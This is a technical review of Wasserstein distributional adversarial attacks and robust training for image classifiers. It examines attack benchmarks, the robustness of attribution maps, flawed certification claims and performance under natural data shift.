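This approximation weakens the attack for some networks. On Zhang 2019, the original TRADES network, accuracy was 70.6% under the pointwise attack, 64.0% under the batch version and 57.6% under the full p = 2 attack. The batch version therefore achieved only half of the full attack's further reduction in accuracy. On Cui 2023, the batch version and the full attack were almost equally strong.

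To fine-tune a network, Bai and colleagues either added a little noise to all parameters and trained the whole network, or reset the last layer and trained only that. They trained on 40,000 of the original CIFAR-10 training images and used the other 10,000 to choose the best epoch. The table shows test accuracies in per cent before and after fine-tuning, for the best configuration of each network. Both attacks take 20 steps and have a radius of 8/255, measured by the largest pixel change.

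| Network | Unperturbed | Pointwise attack | p = 2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang 2019, WRN-34-10 | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| Chen 2024, WRN-34-10 | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Gowal 2020, WRN-28-10 | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| Cui 2023, WRN-28-10 | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| Wang 2023, WRN-28-10 | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

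Accuracy under the p = 2 attack rose for all five networks, by 1.2 to 9.7 points, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell by 1.0 to 3.6 points. The two networks trained only on the original images also improved under pointwise attacks. The other three, trained with extra photographs or millions of synthetic images, lost 1.4 to 3.1 points under pointwise attacks. Bai and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on the small original dataset causes this drop. The paper's abstract describes pointwise robustness as maintained, which is accurate for the first two networks but overstates the results for the other three.

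The training settings had to suit the network. Training only the last layer of Zhang 2019 reduced its accuracy under both attacks. Training all of Cui 2023 with a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01 cut its p = 2 accuracy to about 19%.

The experiments compare the fine-tuned networks with the same networks before fine-tuning, so they do not separate the effect of the distributional attack from that of 20 more epochs of adversarial training. The p = 2 test also uses the same attack as the training, so a network could improve by learning to resist W-PGD's particular search without becoming equally robust to other attacks in the same ball. This is hardest to rule out for Cui 2023 and Wang 2023, where the best results came from retraining only the last layer. The pointwise test is also weak. Before fine-tuning, Zhang 2019 kept 57.05% accuracy under 20-step gradient descent, 4 points more than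 under AutoAttack, and this difference is larger than the 2.9-point pointwise gain.

### WDA and WDA++

The Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA) of Le and colleagues splits the probability of each test image, leaving a share 1 − 1/κ on the original and moving the remaining 1/κ to a perturbed version. Because only part of the probability moves, it can move farther, up to κ^(1/p) · δ. With κ = 1, all of it moves and the attack is pointwise.

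WDA searches for the perturbed image in 20 iterations. In each of the first 10, it tries one step for every wrong label, in the direction that most raises that label's score relative to the correct label's, and keeps the step that brings a wrong label closest to outscoring the correct one. It then targets only that label for the remaining 10 iterations, because switching between labels can make the search oscillate. With a radius of 8/255, a step size of 0.005 was too small to reach the lowest accuracy within 20 iterations and 0.1 overshot, so a badly tuned attack would have made the same network look more robust.

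Splitting every image equally uses the budget inefficiently. With κ = 2, half of the probability stays on the original images, so accuracy cannot fall below half its unperturbed value. For p = 2, WDA with κ = 2 left a higher accuracy than AutoAttack on all 20 networks that Le and colleagues tested. The Wasserstein ball contains the pointwise ball of the same radius, so AutoAttack's perturbations were also allowed under the Wasserstein threat, and WDA with κ = 2 was not a good attack for it.

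WDA++ divides the budget much better. It first estimates for each image the distance dᵢ to the nearest misclassified input, then allocates to the image an amount tᵢ of the total cost and moves a share

1/κᵢ = min{1, tᵢ / dᵢ^p}

of its probability there. The average of the tᵢ may be at most δ^p. The attack favours images that are cheap to misclassify and saves the budget that W-PGD would spend on hard ones. W-PGD's common shrinking factor has a related weakness, because it can pull an image that has just crossed the decision boundary back to the correct side.

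The table shows selected results as percentage accuracies. Swin-L is a large transformer, and ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Data, distance and radius | Network | Unperturbed | AutoAttack, pointwise | W-PGD, p = 2 | WDA++, p = 2 | WDA++, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest pixel change, 8/255 | Bartoldson 2024, WRN-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 58.71 | 46.46 | 32.90 |
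| Same | Wang 2023, WRN-28-10 | 92.44 | 67.31 | 52.03 | 36.91 | 23.81 |
| Same | Xu 2023, WRN-28-10 | 93.69 | 63.89 | 52.48 | 46.04 | 36.27 |
| Same | Sehwag 2021, ResNet-18 | 84.59 | 55.54 | 46.58 | 27.38 | 15.23 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 0.5 | Wang 2023, WRN-70-16 | 95.54 | 84.97 | 70.09 | 66.73 | 55.57 |
| CIFAR-100, largest pixel change, 8/255 | Cui 2023, WRN-28-10 | 73.85 | 39.18 | 24.64 | 10.85 | 6.71 |
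| ImageNet, largest pixel change, 4/255 | Xu 2025, Swin-L | 78.62 | 59.68 | 48.68 | 30.96 | 17.96 |

The two p = 2 columns test the same threat, so the difference between them measures how much the attack has improved. For CIFAR-10 and the largest pixel change, WDA++ left between 6 and 19 points less accuracy than W-PGD. For Wang 2023, the estimated robust accuracy fell from 52% to 37%, although the network had not changed. This 15-point drop is about four times the gain from fine-tuning the same network. Confirming that gain would require testing the fine-tuned version against WDA++.

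The advantage must come from better search directions and a better division of the budget. Le and colleagues attribute it partly to the larger number of support points, since their perturbed distribution may occupy two locations per test image. This is unlikely, because splitting can lower accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points on 10,000 images.

They report that WDA takes about as long as projected gradient descent on ImageNet, or less time, although they acknowledge in their conclusion that evaluating several candidate steps per iteration adds computation.

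The p = 1 scores do not depend on making most images unrecognisable. On Bartoldson 2024, WDA++ changed the predictions for 61% of the test images from correct to wrong. If it used the full budget, these images changed by an average of 8/0.61, or about 13, on the scale from 0 to 255. That is more than the pointwise limit of 8, but far less than the change of about 128 that can turn any image plain grey.

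### Distributional scores and pointwise accuracy at larger radii

When the loss counts errors, the best distributional attack starts with the images that need the smallest perturbation to be misclassified. The remaining accuracy is therefore the pointwise accuracy at some cut-off distance, except that the attacker may move only part of one image's probability mass. This means that pointwise accuracy at all radii determines distributional accuracy for every p and δ.

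The published scores for Wang 2023 (WRN-28-10) allow a rough estimate of its accuracy at larger radii. WDA with κ = 2 and p = 1 reduced accuracy to 60.96%. Half of the probability stayed on the original images, where accuracy is 92.44%, so accuracy on the other half, which could move by up to 16/255, was 2 × 60.96 − 92.44 = 29.48%. The same calculation for p = 2, where the score was 72.67%, gives 52.90% at 11.3/255. The following curve combines these estimates with the results of Bai and colleagues for smaller radii.

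| Largest permitted pixel change | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 11.3/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise accuracy (%) | 92.4 | 88.4 | 83.1 | 67.3 | 52.9 | 29.5 |

If the distances to the decision boundary are spread evenly within each interval, misclassifying every image within 16/255 of the boundary requires a root mean square move of 8.0/255 over the whole test set, which is the budget of the p = 2 attack with δ = 8/255. Such an attack should reduce accuracy to about 29%. WDA++ reduced it to 37% and W-PGD to 52%, so a better attack may be possible. However, the estimate depends on the even spread. If every image were at the far end of its interval, the same budget would reduce accuracy only to 39%.

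With p = 1, misclassifying every image that needs a move of at most 16/255 takes an average move of about 5.7/255. An attacker with δ = 8/255 would have budget left for images that need larger moves, which is consistent with the lower score of 23.8% for p = 1.

The curve may also explain the mixed results of fine-tuning. Training with p = 2 rewards a network for classifying images correctly at distances well beyond 8/255. A network can improve at those distances while losing accuracy on unperturbed images and at 8/255, as three of the five networks did.

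### Do standard benchmarks overestimate robustness?

Le and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack and RobustBench "significantly overestimate robustness" because they test only pointwise attacks. The largest gaps they report, such as 73.7% versus 32.9% for Bartoldson 2024, compare a pointwise threat with a p = 1 threat at the same δ. These gaps show that the p = 1 attacker is stronger and don't reveal an error in the benchmark.

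Equal δ is also not a natural basis for comparison. For Wang 2023, the calculation above puts the p = 2 threat at 8/255 roughly level with a pointwise threat at 16/255. Accuracy is expected to fall when the pointwise radius doubles, and that drop doesn't mean the pointwise score at 8/255 was too high.

Tests under the same pointwise threat are a fairer way to judge the benchmark. Le and colleagues ran Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), a newer combination of attacks, first with projected gradient descent and then with WDA replacing it. Accuracy under the two versions never differed by more than 0.09 points. The WDA version left less accuracy on 10 of the 20 networks, the same on 5 and more on 5, so the paper's statement that it consistently achieves the lowest accuracy is incorrect.

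The A³ scores were at most 0.2 points lower than the AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 2.6 points lower on ImageNet. If all attacks ran on the same images, AutoAttack overestimates pointwise robustness on some ImageNet networks, but the error is a small fraction of the gaps in the main comparison.

The criticism is stronger when someone uses a pointwise score to answer a different question. For example, judging how tight a certificate for the p = 1 ball is requires a p = 1 attack. Similarly, a user who expects a few badly distorted images among many clean ones learns little from accuracy at a single pointwise radius.

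Distributional scores can also change which network looks best. Among the seven CIFAR-10 networks that Le and colleagues tested with perturbations measured by the largest pixel change, Xu 2023 has the second-lowest accuracy under AutoAttack and the highest under WDA++ with p = 1. Its decision boundary may be farther from many of the images it still classifies correctly under attack at 8/255. But WDA also searches less effectively on this network. In the pointwise test, WDA left Xu 2023 with 2.5 points more accuracy than AutoAttack did, compared with less than 0.8 points for the other six. Some of its lead under WDA++ may therefore come from perturbations that the attack failed to find.

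## Experiments on attributions

Nobody appears to have tested the Wasserstein objective for attributions. Chen and colleagues derived it but trained only the uncertainty-set version. A limited literature search found no later paper that trains or tests the Wasserstein version, although one may exist. The closest recent work is the December 2025 paper *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, but its guarantees concern the influence of training examples, and a direct extension to deep networks gave ranges too wide to guarantee anything.

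Sharing the attack budget across images could matter for attributions, as it did for predictions. An attacker with a shared budget would move images farther if their attributions change quickly, so results for pointwise attribution attacks may be of little use in assessing this threat.

### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, look for a small perturbation u that changes an attribution map as much as possible:

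max over ‖u‖ ≤ ε of D( I(x), I(x + u) ), with the same predicted label for x and x + u.

Here I(x) is the map of x, ‖u‖ is the largest pixel change, and D measures how different two maps are. The attack repeatedly takes small steps that raise D and clips any pixel change above ε. It then returns the image with the highest D among those that kept their label. D can be the loss of attribution from the k pixels that were originally most important, or the distance that the map's centre of mass moves. An attacker can also choose a region and maximise the attribution inside it. In one example, this moved the explanation for a correctly classified truck to a cloud above it.

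A network that is robust to attacks on its predictions can still be vulnerable to attacks on its attribution maps. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the map fastest with the direction that changes the predicted score fastest, and concluded that the two can be orthogonal.

Most later papers report two measures of how well a map survives the attack. Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important pixels that are still among the top k afterwards. Kendall's rank correlation compares the order of every pair of pixels. For maps a and b with d pixels it is

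τ = 2/(d(d − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} sign(aᵢ − aⱼ) · sign(bᵢ − bⱼ),

which is 1 if all pairs keep their order and −1 if all of them reverse it. The table compares two altered versions of a map with the attributions 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Altered map | Top-2 overlap | Kendall's τ | 1-norm distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 2 | 100% | 1 | 4 | 0.99 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 50% | 0 | 4 | 0.87 |

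Both alterations have the same 1-norm distance from the original, but only one of them changes which pixels look important.

Rank measures have the opposite weakness, because they ignore how much pixels differ in importance. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel of 512 ImageNet images by 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, yet the maps' overall shape hardly changed. The shift in the centre of mass matched people's impression of the change better than either rank correlation or top-k overlap. A low overlap may therefore mean only that neighbouring pixels have swapped ranks.

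Kendall's τ is also hard to compare between datasets. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give every black pixel an attribution of exactly zero. If four fifths of an image are black, 64% of pixel pairs are tied and count as zero in the formula, so even an unchanged map scores 0.36. Some software corrects for ties, but a perturbation that lightens the background still breaks the ties at random. This may be one reason scores on MNIST are low for every training method.

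### Results on four datasets

Chen and colleagues tested IG-NORM, which adds the worst 1-norm of the attributions to the ordinary loss, and IG-SUM-NORM, which adds an attribution term to the adversarial loss. They compared both with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Flower (17 kinds of flowers). The largest permitted pixel change was 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for the others. Each cell of the next table gives the result for adversarial training, then the result for IG-SUM-NORM.

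| Dataset | Accuracy under attack (%) | Top-k overlap (%) | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.47 → 88.17 | 62.56 → 72.45 | 0.242 → 0.311 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.01 → 70.26 | 46.12 → 72.08 | 0.625 → 0.675 |
| GTSRB | 83.24 → 77.12 | 68.85 → 74.04 | 0.752 → 0.768 |
| Flower | 41.91 → 47.06 | 55.87 → 66.33 | 0.778 → 0.797 |

IG-SUM-NORM has the more stable attribution maps on all four datasets, but its accuracy under attack is 3 to 6 points lower on three of them. On Flower it does better on every measure, but the test set has only 136 images, so the lead in accuracy comes from seven images and could easily be chance.

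Adversarial training stabilises the attribution maps considerably, even without an attribution term. On Flower it raises top-k overlap from 8% to 56%, and IG-SUM-NORM adds another 10 points. Stabilising the maps does less to protect accuracy. IG-NORM, which has no separate adversarial loss, reaches 65% overlap on Flower but only 24% accuracy under attack. Its Kendall correlation is also slightly lower than that of adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST and Flower, so the paper's claim of consistently better attributions holds for IG-SUM-NORM but not for IG-NORM.

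Training penalises d_IG, whereas the test compares two maps that a user would see. Although the two quantities can differ greatly, the results suggest that lowering d_IG usually makes the maps more stable. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with maps made from the gradient at a single point, although they had trained with integrated gradients. IG-SUM-NORM kept its lead on three datasets, but on Fashion-MNIST its overlap was 55%, compared with 58% for adversarial training. The large gain on that dataset is therefore specific to maps made with integrated gradients.

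Attribution maps can look stable only because the attack failed. Chen and colleagues found the attack less effective on small images with a small ε. An ordinary network kept 54% overlap on GTSRB, compared with 8% on Flower, so the GTSRB scores are a weaker test of stability.

### A term that training barely reduced

When IG-NORM training stopped on MNIST, the ordinary loss was typically around 1, while the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. These may be totals over a batch of images, since a loss of 1 would be high for a network with 98.7% accuracy, but the ratio is the same either way. Chen and colleagues take the high attribution term as a sign that the optimisation was ineffective. They suggest that the second derivatives may be numerically unstable or the architecture unsuited to robust attributions. A high final value does not prove that the optimisation failed, because nobody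 knows how low the term can go.

Both the search for the worst x′ and the parameter update need second derivatives. Chen and colleagues approximate the integral by a sum over m points on the path, so each evaluation requires computing m gradients and then differentiating them. On MNIST they used 40 attack steps with m = 10 and one parameter update with m = 50. This requires differentiating 450 gradients per training example, whereas adversarial training with the same number of attack steps needs only 41 ordinary gradients. They kept m low in the attack to save time, so the attack maximised a cruder approximation than the update used. In deeper networks, training became very unstable.

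The strongest evidence of an optimisation problem comes from a test of ten values of m in the parameter update. A higher m approximates the integral more closely and should, if anything, give better results, but the scores rose and fell with no clear pattern:

| m | Accuracy under attack (%) | Top-k overlap (%) | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78.05 | 67.14 | 0.257 |
| 40 | 73.41 | 64.76 | 0.273 |
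| 50 | 81.43 | 71.36 | 0.284 |
| 60 | 89.25 | 63.55 | 0.223 |
| 100 | 89.36 | 59.70 | 0.221 |

Chen and colleagues chose m = 50 because it gave the most stable attributions, and they report this row's scores for IG-NORM in the main comparison. This choice overstates the method's advantage. Averaged over all ten values of m, the overlap is 67.7%, which is 5 points above adversarial training, compared with 9 points at m = 50. At m = 100, IG-NORM is below adversarial training on all three measures. The two runs with the highest accuracy under attack also have the lowest overlap, so even with a fixed objective, training can end at quite different trade-offs between stable predictions and stable attributions.

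### Later training methods

Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, object that Chen and colleagues treat attribution changes equally on every pixel and consider only the correct class. They add two terms to adversarial training. The first encourages the attribution map for the correct class to concentrate on a few pixels and the map for the strongest wrong class to spread evenly over the image. The second penalises changes in each pixel's attribution. If the attribution moves against its original sign, the penalty is the size of the change. If it moves further in its original direction, that size is multiplied by the original attribution, so the same change is penalised more on important pixels.

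The weighted term treats IG(x, x′) as the difference between the maps of x and x′, which is incorrect for most perturbations. The method may still work as a heuristic, and its reported scores are higher than those of IG-SUM-NORM on all four datasets. Overlap is 81.0% on MNIST, 81.5% on Fashion-MNIST, 77.2% on GTSRB and 69.5% on Flower, 3 to 9 points higher than with IG-SUM-NORM. Accuracy under attack is also higher, and on the first three datasets it is 1 to 3 points below that of adversarial training. Training takes at most 20 to 25% longer than with the earlier method.

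Sarkar and colleagues describe their own scores as medians, but the scores they give for the earlier methods are identical to those of Chen and colleagues, who describe them as averages. The two sets of scores are not fully comparable, because a few images with badly disturbed maps would lower an average much more than a median.

The choice of network can matter as much as the attribution terms. When Sarkar and colleagues switched to a much wider network and other training settings on Flower, adversarial training alone improved from 55.9% to 80.8% overlap and from 41.9% to 69.9% accuracy under attack. Their own method reached 95.5% and 74.3% on the wider network, so the attribution terms still helped.

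The four-pixel example illustrates why Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, criticise the 1-norm. They propose cosine similarity, which depends on a map's direction but not its length. Their theorem links a higher cosine to a higher expected Kendall correlation, but only for non-negative maps that differ by a restricted sequence of swaps and reductions. The two measures can still disagree on individual maps. For example, swapping attributions of 1.01 and 1.00 in a two-pixel map leaves the cosine close to 1 but lowers Kendall's τ from 1 to −1. The cosine arguably describes this change better, since no user would notice the swap.

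Their regulariser, IGR, adds λ(1 − cos(IG(x), IG(x′))) to an existing adversarial training objective, where IG(x) is the integrated gradients attribution map of x, computed from a black baseline, and x′ is the perturbed input. IGR reuses the perturbation that adversarial training has already found by attacking the prediction, so it doesn't need a separate search for the one that changes the attribution most. The table shows their results under a 200-step attribution attack.

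| Training method | MNIST: top-k overlap (%) | MNIST: Kendall's τ | CIFAR-10: top-k overlap (%) | CIFAR-10: Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.21 | 0.096 | 46.71 | 0.166 |
| Adversarial training | 34.35 | 0.185 | 72.21 | 0.558 |
| Adversarial training + IGR | 33.40 | 0.158 | 73.37 | 0.578 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 41.53 | 0.224 | 78.70 | 0.690 |
| TRADES | 36.37 | 0.213 | 78.28 | 0.690 |
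| TRADES + IGR | 56.13 | 0.454 | 80.26 | 0.694 |

On CIFAR-10, TRADES has practically the same scores as IG-SUM-NORM, although its objective has no attribution term. Its penalty on changes in the predictions is apparently enough to stabilise the attribution maps on this dataset too. An attribution method therefore needs to beat TRADES, as well as the older adversarial training, to show that its extra term is worthwhile.

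Adding IGR to TRADES made a large difference on MNIST and a small one on CIFAR-10. But adding it to plain adversarial training lowered both measures on MNIST, which contradicts the paper's statement that IGR improves on every baseline. On CIFAR-10, IGR changed accuracy under projected gradient descent by less than one point in either direction for all three methods Wang and Kong combined it with. At least in these experiments, making the maps more stable did not make predictions noticeably less stable.

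IG-SUM-NORM's overlap on MNIST is 41.5% here but 72.5% in the original paper. The two tests use different networks, numbers of attack steps and ways of combining repeated attacks, so one cannot rank methods by comparing numbers across papers.

### Bounds on the change in a map

All these scores come from attacks, and a better attack could lower them. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, try to bound the worst change directly. If the map is a linear function of the input near x, a perturbation of Euclidean length ε changes it by at most ξε, where ξ is the largest singular value of the map's derivative, the most that the derivative can stretch any direction. In more than 10 million attacks, no change exceeded their bounds. But a neural network's map is only approximately linear, so the bound is an estimate, not a certificate. Computing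 it also requires second derivatives, so rectified linear units must be replaced with a smooth function. If the perturbation is limited by its largest pixel change instead, the exact problem is NP-hard, and the simplest bound grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which is a factor of 28 for an MNIST digit and 222 for a Flower image.

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, drop the linearity assumption by averaging the map over random inputs in a Euclidean ball of radius r around the image. Let h(x) be this smoothed map, and let M be the greatest length that an unsmoothed map can have. The balls around x and x′ overlap if the two images are close, and the shared part contributes equally to both averages. If v is the volume that lies in exactly one of the balls, divided by the volume of a single ball, then

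‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ≤ Mv.

This inequality is correct. The theorem then claims that the cosine similarity of h(x) and h(x′) is at least

‖h(x)‖ / √(‖h(x)‖² + M²v²),

which does not follow. The formula is the cosine when the change is at right angles to the original map, and a change that also shortens the map turns it further. If the map has length 1 and can change by up to 0.5, the formula gives 0.894, but the lowest possible cosine is 0.866. If the map can change by more than its own length, it can even reverse direction, and no positive bound follows. The formula then gives less than 0.71. All the certified values in the paper are in this range, from 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet.

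A simple function contradicts the theorem. Suppose a network with 784 inputs outputs the smaller of two pixel values, 0.3 and 0.6, and ignores the other pixels. Integrated gradients from a black baseline attribute the output entirely to the pixel with the smaller value. Swapping the two values moves the image a distance of about 0.42 and shifts the attribution entirely to the other pixel. Smoothing with r = 0.5 hardly changes this, because noise in so many dimensions moves any single pixel by only about 0.02. The cosine between the two attributions is almost zero, but with M = 1 the formula guarantees about 0.15.

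Wang and Kong attacked 200,000 images for each setting on MNIST and found no violation. The values may describe how trained networks usually behave, but they are not certificates. Under attack on CIFAR-10, smoothing raised the Kendall correlation of an ordinary network from 0.17 to 0.38 but lowered that of IG-NORM from 0.51 to 0.45.

The correct inequality could still be useful for Wasserstein robustness. For a fixed r, v is a concave function of the distance between the images, so the averaging argument that Kumar and colleagues used for accuracy also applies here. If the average distance moved is at most δ, the average change in the smoothed map is at most M times v at distance δ. With 784 pixels, r = 3.5 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.32M. The guarantee covers the whole p = 1 ball and requires neither second derivatives nor a search for perturbations. However, it limits only the length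 of the change in the map, not how much the order of the pixels changes.

### Stable maps can be wrong

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a robust attribution need not be correct. For the earlier function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), a gradient map at x = 2 does not change under any small perturbation, but it wrongly assigns zero attribution to the only input. Two very different maps can also both be correct. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient map accurately describes the network's sensitivity at both the original and the perturbed image, and that the maps differ because the network's behaviour changes between the two.

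The overlap and correlation scores compare the network's maps only with each other, so they cannot detect a map that is stable but misleading. Sarkar and colleagues asked ten people which of three maps was truest to the object in the image. On Flower, 70% chose the map from their method, 30% chose the one from Chen and colleagues' method, and nobody chose the one from adversarial training. This measures whether a map highlights what a person would look at. If a network recognises a flower by its background, an accurate map should highlight the background, but people would rate that map lower. Chen and colleagues suggest that robust attributions might discourage networks from relying on such accidental cues, but leave this for future research.

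## Tests on data that shifted without an attacker

The data a network receives can change without an attack, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, a car drives into fog, or a model trained on one year's records stays in use the next year. Researchers often cite such shifts as a reason for Wasserstein training, but there is little direct evidence that it helps neural networks handle them. The experiments on networks are small and mostly use artificial data. The largest comparison on natural shifts uses tabular data, and its main finding is about distributionally robust methods in general.

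### When robust training should help

The theory limits the loss on a new distribution only if that distribution lies in the ball, and even then an ordinary model may do better on it than a robust one. In the earlier example, models A and B have ordinary losses of 0.2 and 0.45 and slopes of 3 and 1, and robust training with ρ = 0.04 selects B. If every input moves by 0.1 in the harmful direction, the transport cost is only 0.01, and A has the lower loss, at 0.5 compared with 0.55 for B. Model B is better only if the inputs move by more than 0.125.

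Many natural shifts lie outside the Wasserstein ball. For example, the ball excludes any change in the class proportions, because changing a label has infinite transport cost. A user can account for such a change by bounding the loss for each class separately and weighting the bounds by the new proportions.

A change in how labels depend on inputs, which statisticians call a Y|X-shift, is harder to deal with. (If only the distribution of the inputs changes, it is an X-shift.) For example, people with the same recorded education and occupation may earn less in one region than in another. The attacker cannot change labels, so it can only imitate such a shift by moving inputs. Suppose the inputs 0 and 10 are equally likely and have different labels. Exchanging the labels keeps the class proportions the same, so the attacker can produce the new distribution by swapping the inputs, moving each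 a squared distance of 100. If only the label at 0 changes, the class proportions change too. Moving inputs cannot produce that distribution, so the squared distance to it is infinite.

Even a pure X-shift can be very large when measured by pixel distance. About four fifths of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image are black. Turning them mid-grey moves the image a squared distance of about 157 and leaves the digit readable, while erasing the digit from a typical image moves it only about 85. A ball large enough to include the grey backgrounds therefore also includes a dataset with every digit erased.

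### When the ball is too large

A model trained against too large a ball makes predictions that are too uncertain to be useful. Suppose two classes are equally common, with every input at −1 for one class and at 1 for the other, and the transport cost is the squared distance. With ρ = 1, the attacker can move every input to 0, where the classes look identical. No classifier can then have a worst-case cross-entropy below log 2, and one that assigns probability ½ to both labels everywhere achieves this value. Robust training therefore does not favour a classifier that separates the original data perfectly over one that ignores the input.

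*Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) tests Wasserstein training on linear regression. The target Y depends on a stable feature S in the same way in every environment, while an unstable feature V equals αY plus noise, and α varies between environments. The training data had 180 examples with α = 1 and 20 with α = −0.1, and the test environments had values of α from −2 to 2. Ordinary training relied heavily on V and failed when α changed. Wasserstein training gave more even errors across the environments as the radius grew, but its average error was much higher than that of ordinary training.

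This result arose because Wasserstein training, with the same transport cost for both features, shrank the coefficients of both S and V. This matches the earlier formula for linear regression, in which robustness penalises the length of the whole weight vector. A useful ball would allow large changes in V but only small ones in S, which requires different transport costs for the two features.

### Distance in a network's features

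One option is to measure distance in the features that a network has learned. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, use the cost

c_θ(x, x′) = ½‖g(x) − g(x′)‖²,

where g(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, and keep the infinite cost for changing a label. They hope that two images with the same content have similar features even if their pixels differ greatly. Their method trains the network briefly, uses 15 steps of gradient ascent to perturb the training digits, adds the perturbed copies to the dataset and repeats this for K rounds. It then trains on the enlarged dataset.

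The networks were trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other digit datasets. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, MNIST-M contains MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, SYN contains computer-generated digits, and USPS contains digits scanned from post. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Test set | Ordinary training | K = 1, γ = 1 | K = 4, γ = 1 | K = 4, range over 11 values of γ |
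|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3 | 28.4 | 33.5 | 30.4–34.6 |
| MNIST-M | 54.8 | 55.7 | 58.4 | 56.7–60.1 |
| SYN | 40.6 | 41.8 | 44.1 | 41.8–45.0 |
| USPS | 78.9 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 76.3–78.4 |

Four rounds raised accuracy by about 4 to 5 points on three of the datasets and lowered it by 2 points on USPS. Volpi and colleagues attribute the drop to the similarity between USPS and MNIST, since their method is designed for domains far from the training data. Only SVHN and USPS contain digits collected independently in the real world, so this experiment shows a gain on one natural shift (SVHN) and a drop on the other (USPS).

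The method also had no access to images from the new domains. ADDA, which adapts a network to unlabelled images from the new domain, did clearly better on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M, but worse on SYN, even with many such images.

It is less clear that the Wasserstein penalty produced the gains. The penalty weight γ in the last column ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁴, a factor of ten billion, yet accuracy varies by only a few points and in no clear direction. With so few ascent steps, the search may have stopped long before a small γ made a difference, and with a step size of 1 it may have overshot at the largest values. The number of rounds had a more consistent effect than γ.

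The feature-space cost also changes during training, so a fixed γ does not give a fixed degree of protection. Multiplying all of a network's features by 10 and dividing its last-layer weights by 10 leaves its predictions unchanged but increases every transport cost by a factor of 100. The gradient that WRM uses is also no longer exact, because the transport cost now depends on θ. Volpi and colleagues leave out the resulting term, −γ∇_θ c_θ, so their update is exact for the last layer but not for the layers that compute the features.

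For large γ, they show that the surrogate acts as a penalty on the last layer. If w_j is the weight vector for label j and p_j its predicted probability, the surrogate exceeds the loss by approximately

‖w_y − Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ‖² / (2γ).

The paper's theorem omits the 2, but its proof includes it. With two labels, the penalty equals (1 − p_y)²‖w₁ − w₂‖²/(2γ), so it almost vanishes once the network is confident of the correct label. The derivation assumes that every possible feature vector comes from some image. Under this assumption, the penalty encourages confident predictions or similar weight vectors, but it does not specifically discourage the network from relying on backgrounds.

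The second experiment trained networks to label every pixel in SYNTHIA, a set of computer-rendered street scenes. The score was the mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions for each class by the total area they cover, then averages over the classes. Each network trained on 900 images of one location in one season, weather condition or time of day. The tests covered ten combinations of two other locations and five conditions.

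Networks trained on highway scenes improved in every case, and their average scores over the ten tests rose from 13–16% to 19–23%. The largest gain, from 13.1% to 21.8%, was for networks trained on night scenes. Networks trained on dawn, fog or night scenes of a New York-like city gained 3 to 4 points, but the average for those trained on spring scenes fell from 20.2% to 17.9%. These improvements are larger than most of the gains on digits, but the scenes are synthetic and the scores remained low.

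### Fitting the cost to data

Another approach learns which changes should be expensive before robust training starts. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the squared Mahalanobis distance,

c(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀ Λ (x − x′),

with the usual infinite cost for changing a label. The matrix Λ determines the price of each direction. To fit it, they form pairs of neighbouring training examples. They then minimise the total squared distance between neighbours with the same label, subject to a minimum total for neighbours with different labels. Directions that separate the classes become expensive, and directions that do not become cheap.

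Suppose two features have separate weights a and b. Over all pairs with the same label, the squared differences add up to 4 in the first feature and 9 in the second. Over pairs with different labels, they add up to 16 and 9. We then minimise 4a + 9b subject to 16a + 9b ≥ 1. The solution is a = 1/16 and b = 0. The attacker can therefore change the second feature at zero cost, so a linear model has to ignore it. Because the objective and the constraint are both linear in Λ, the best matrix assigns a positive cost to only one direction, except in special cases. *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) fits the cost by robust optimisation as well, to make it less sensitive to errors in the data.

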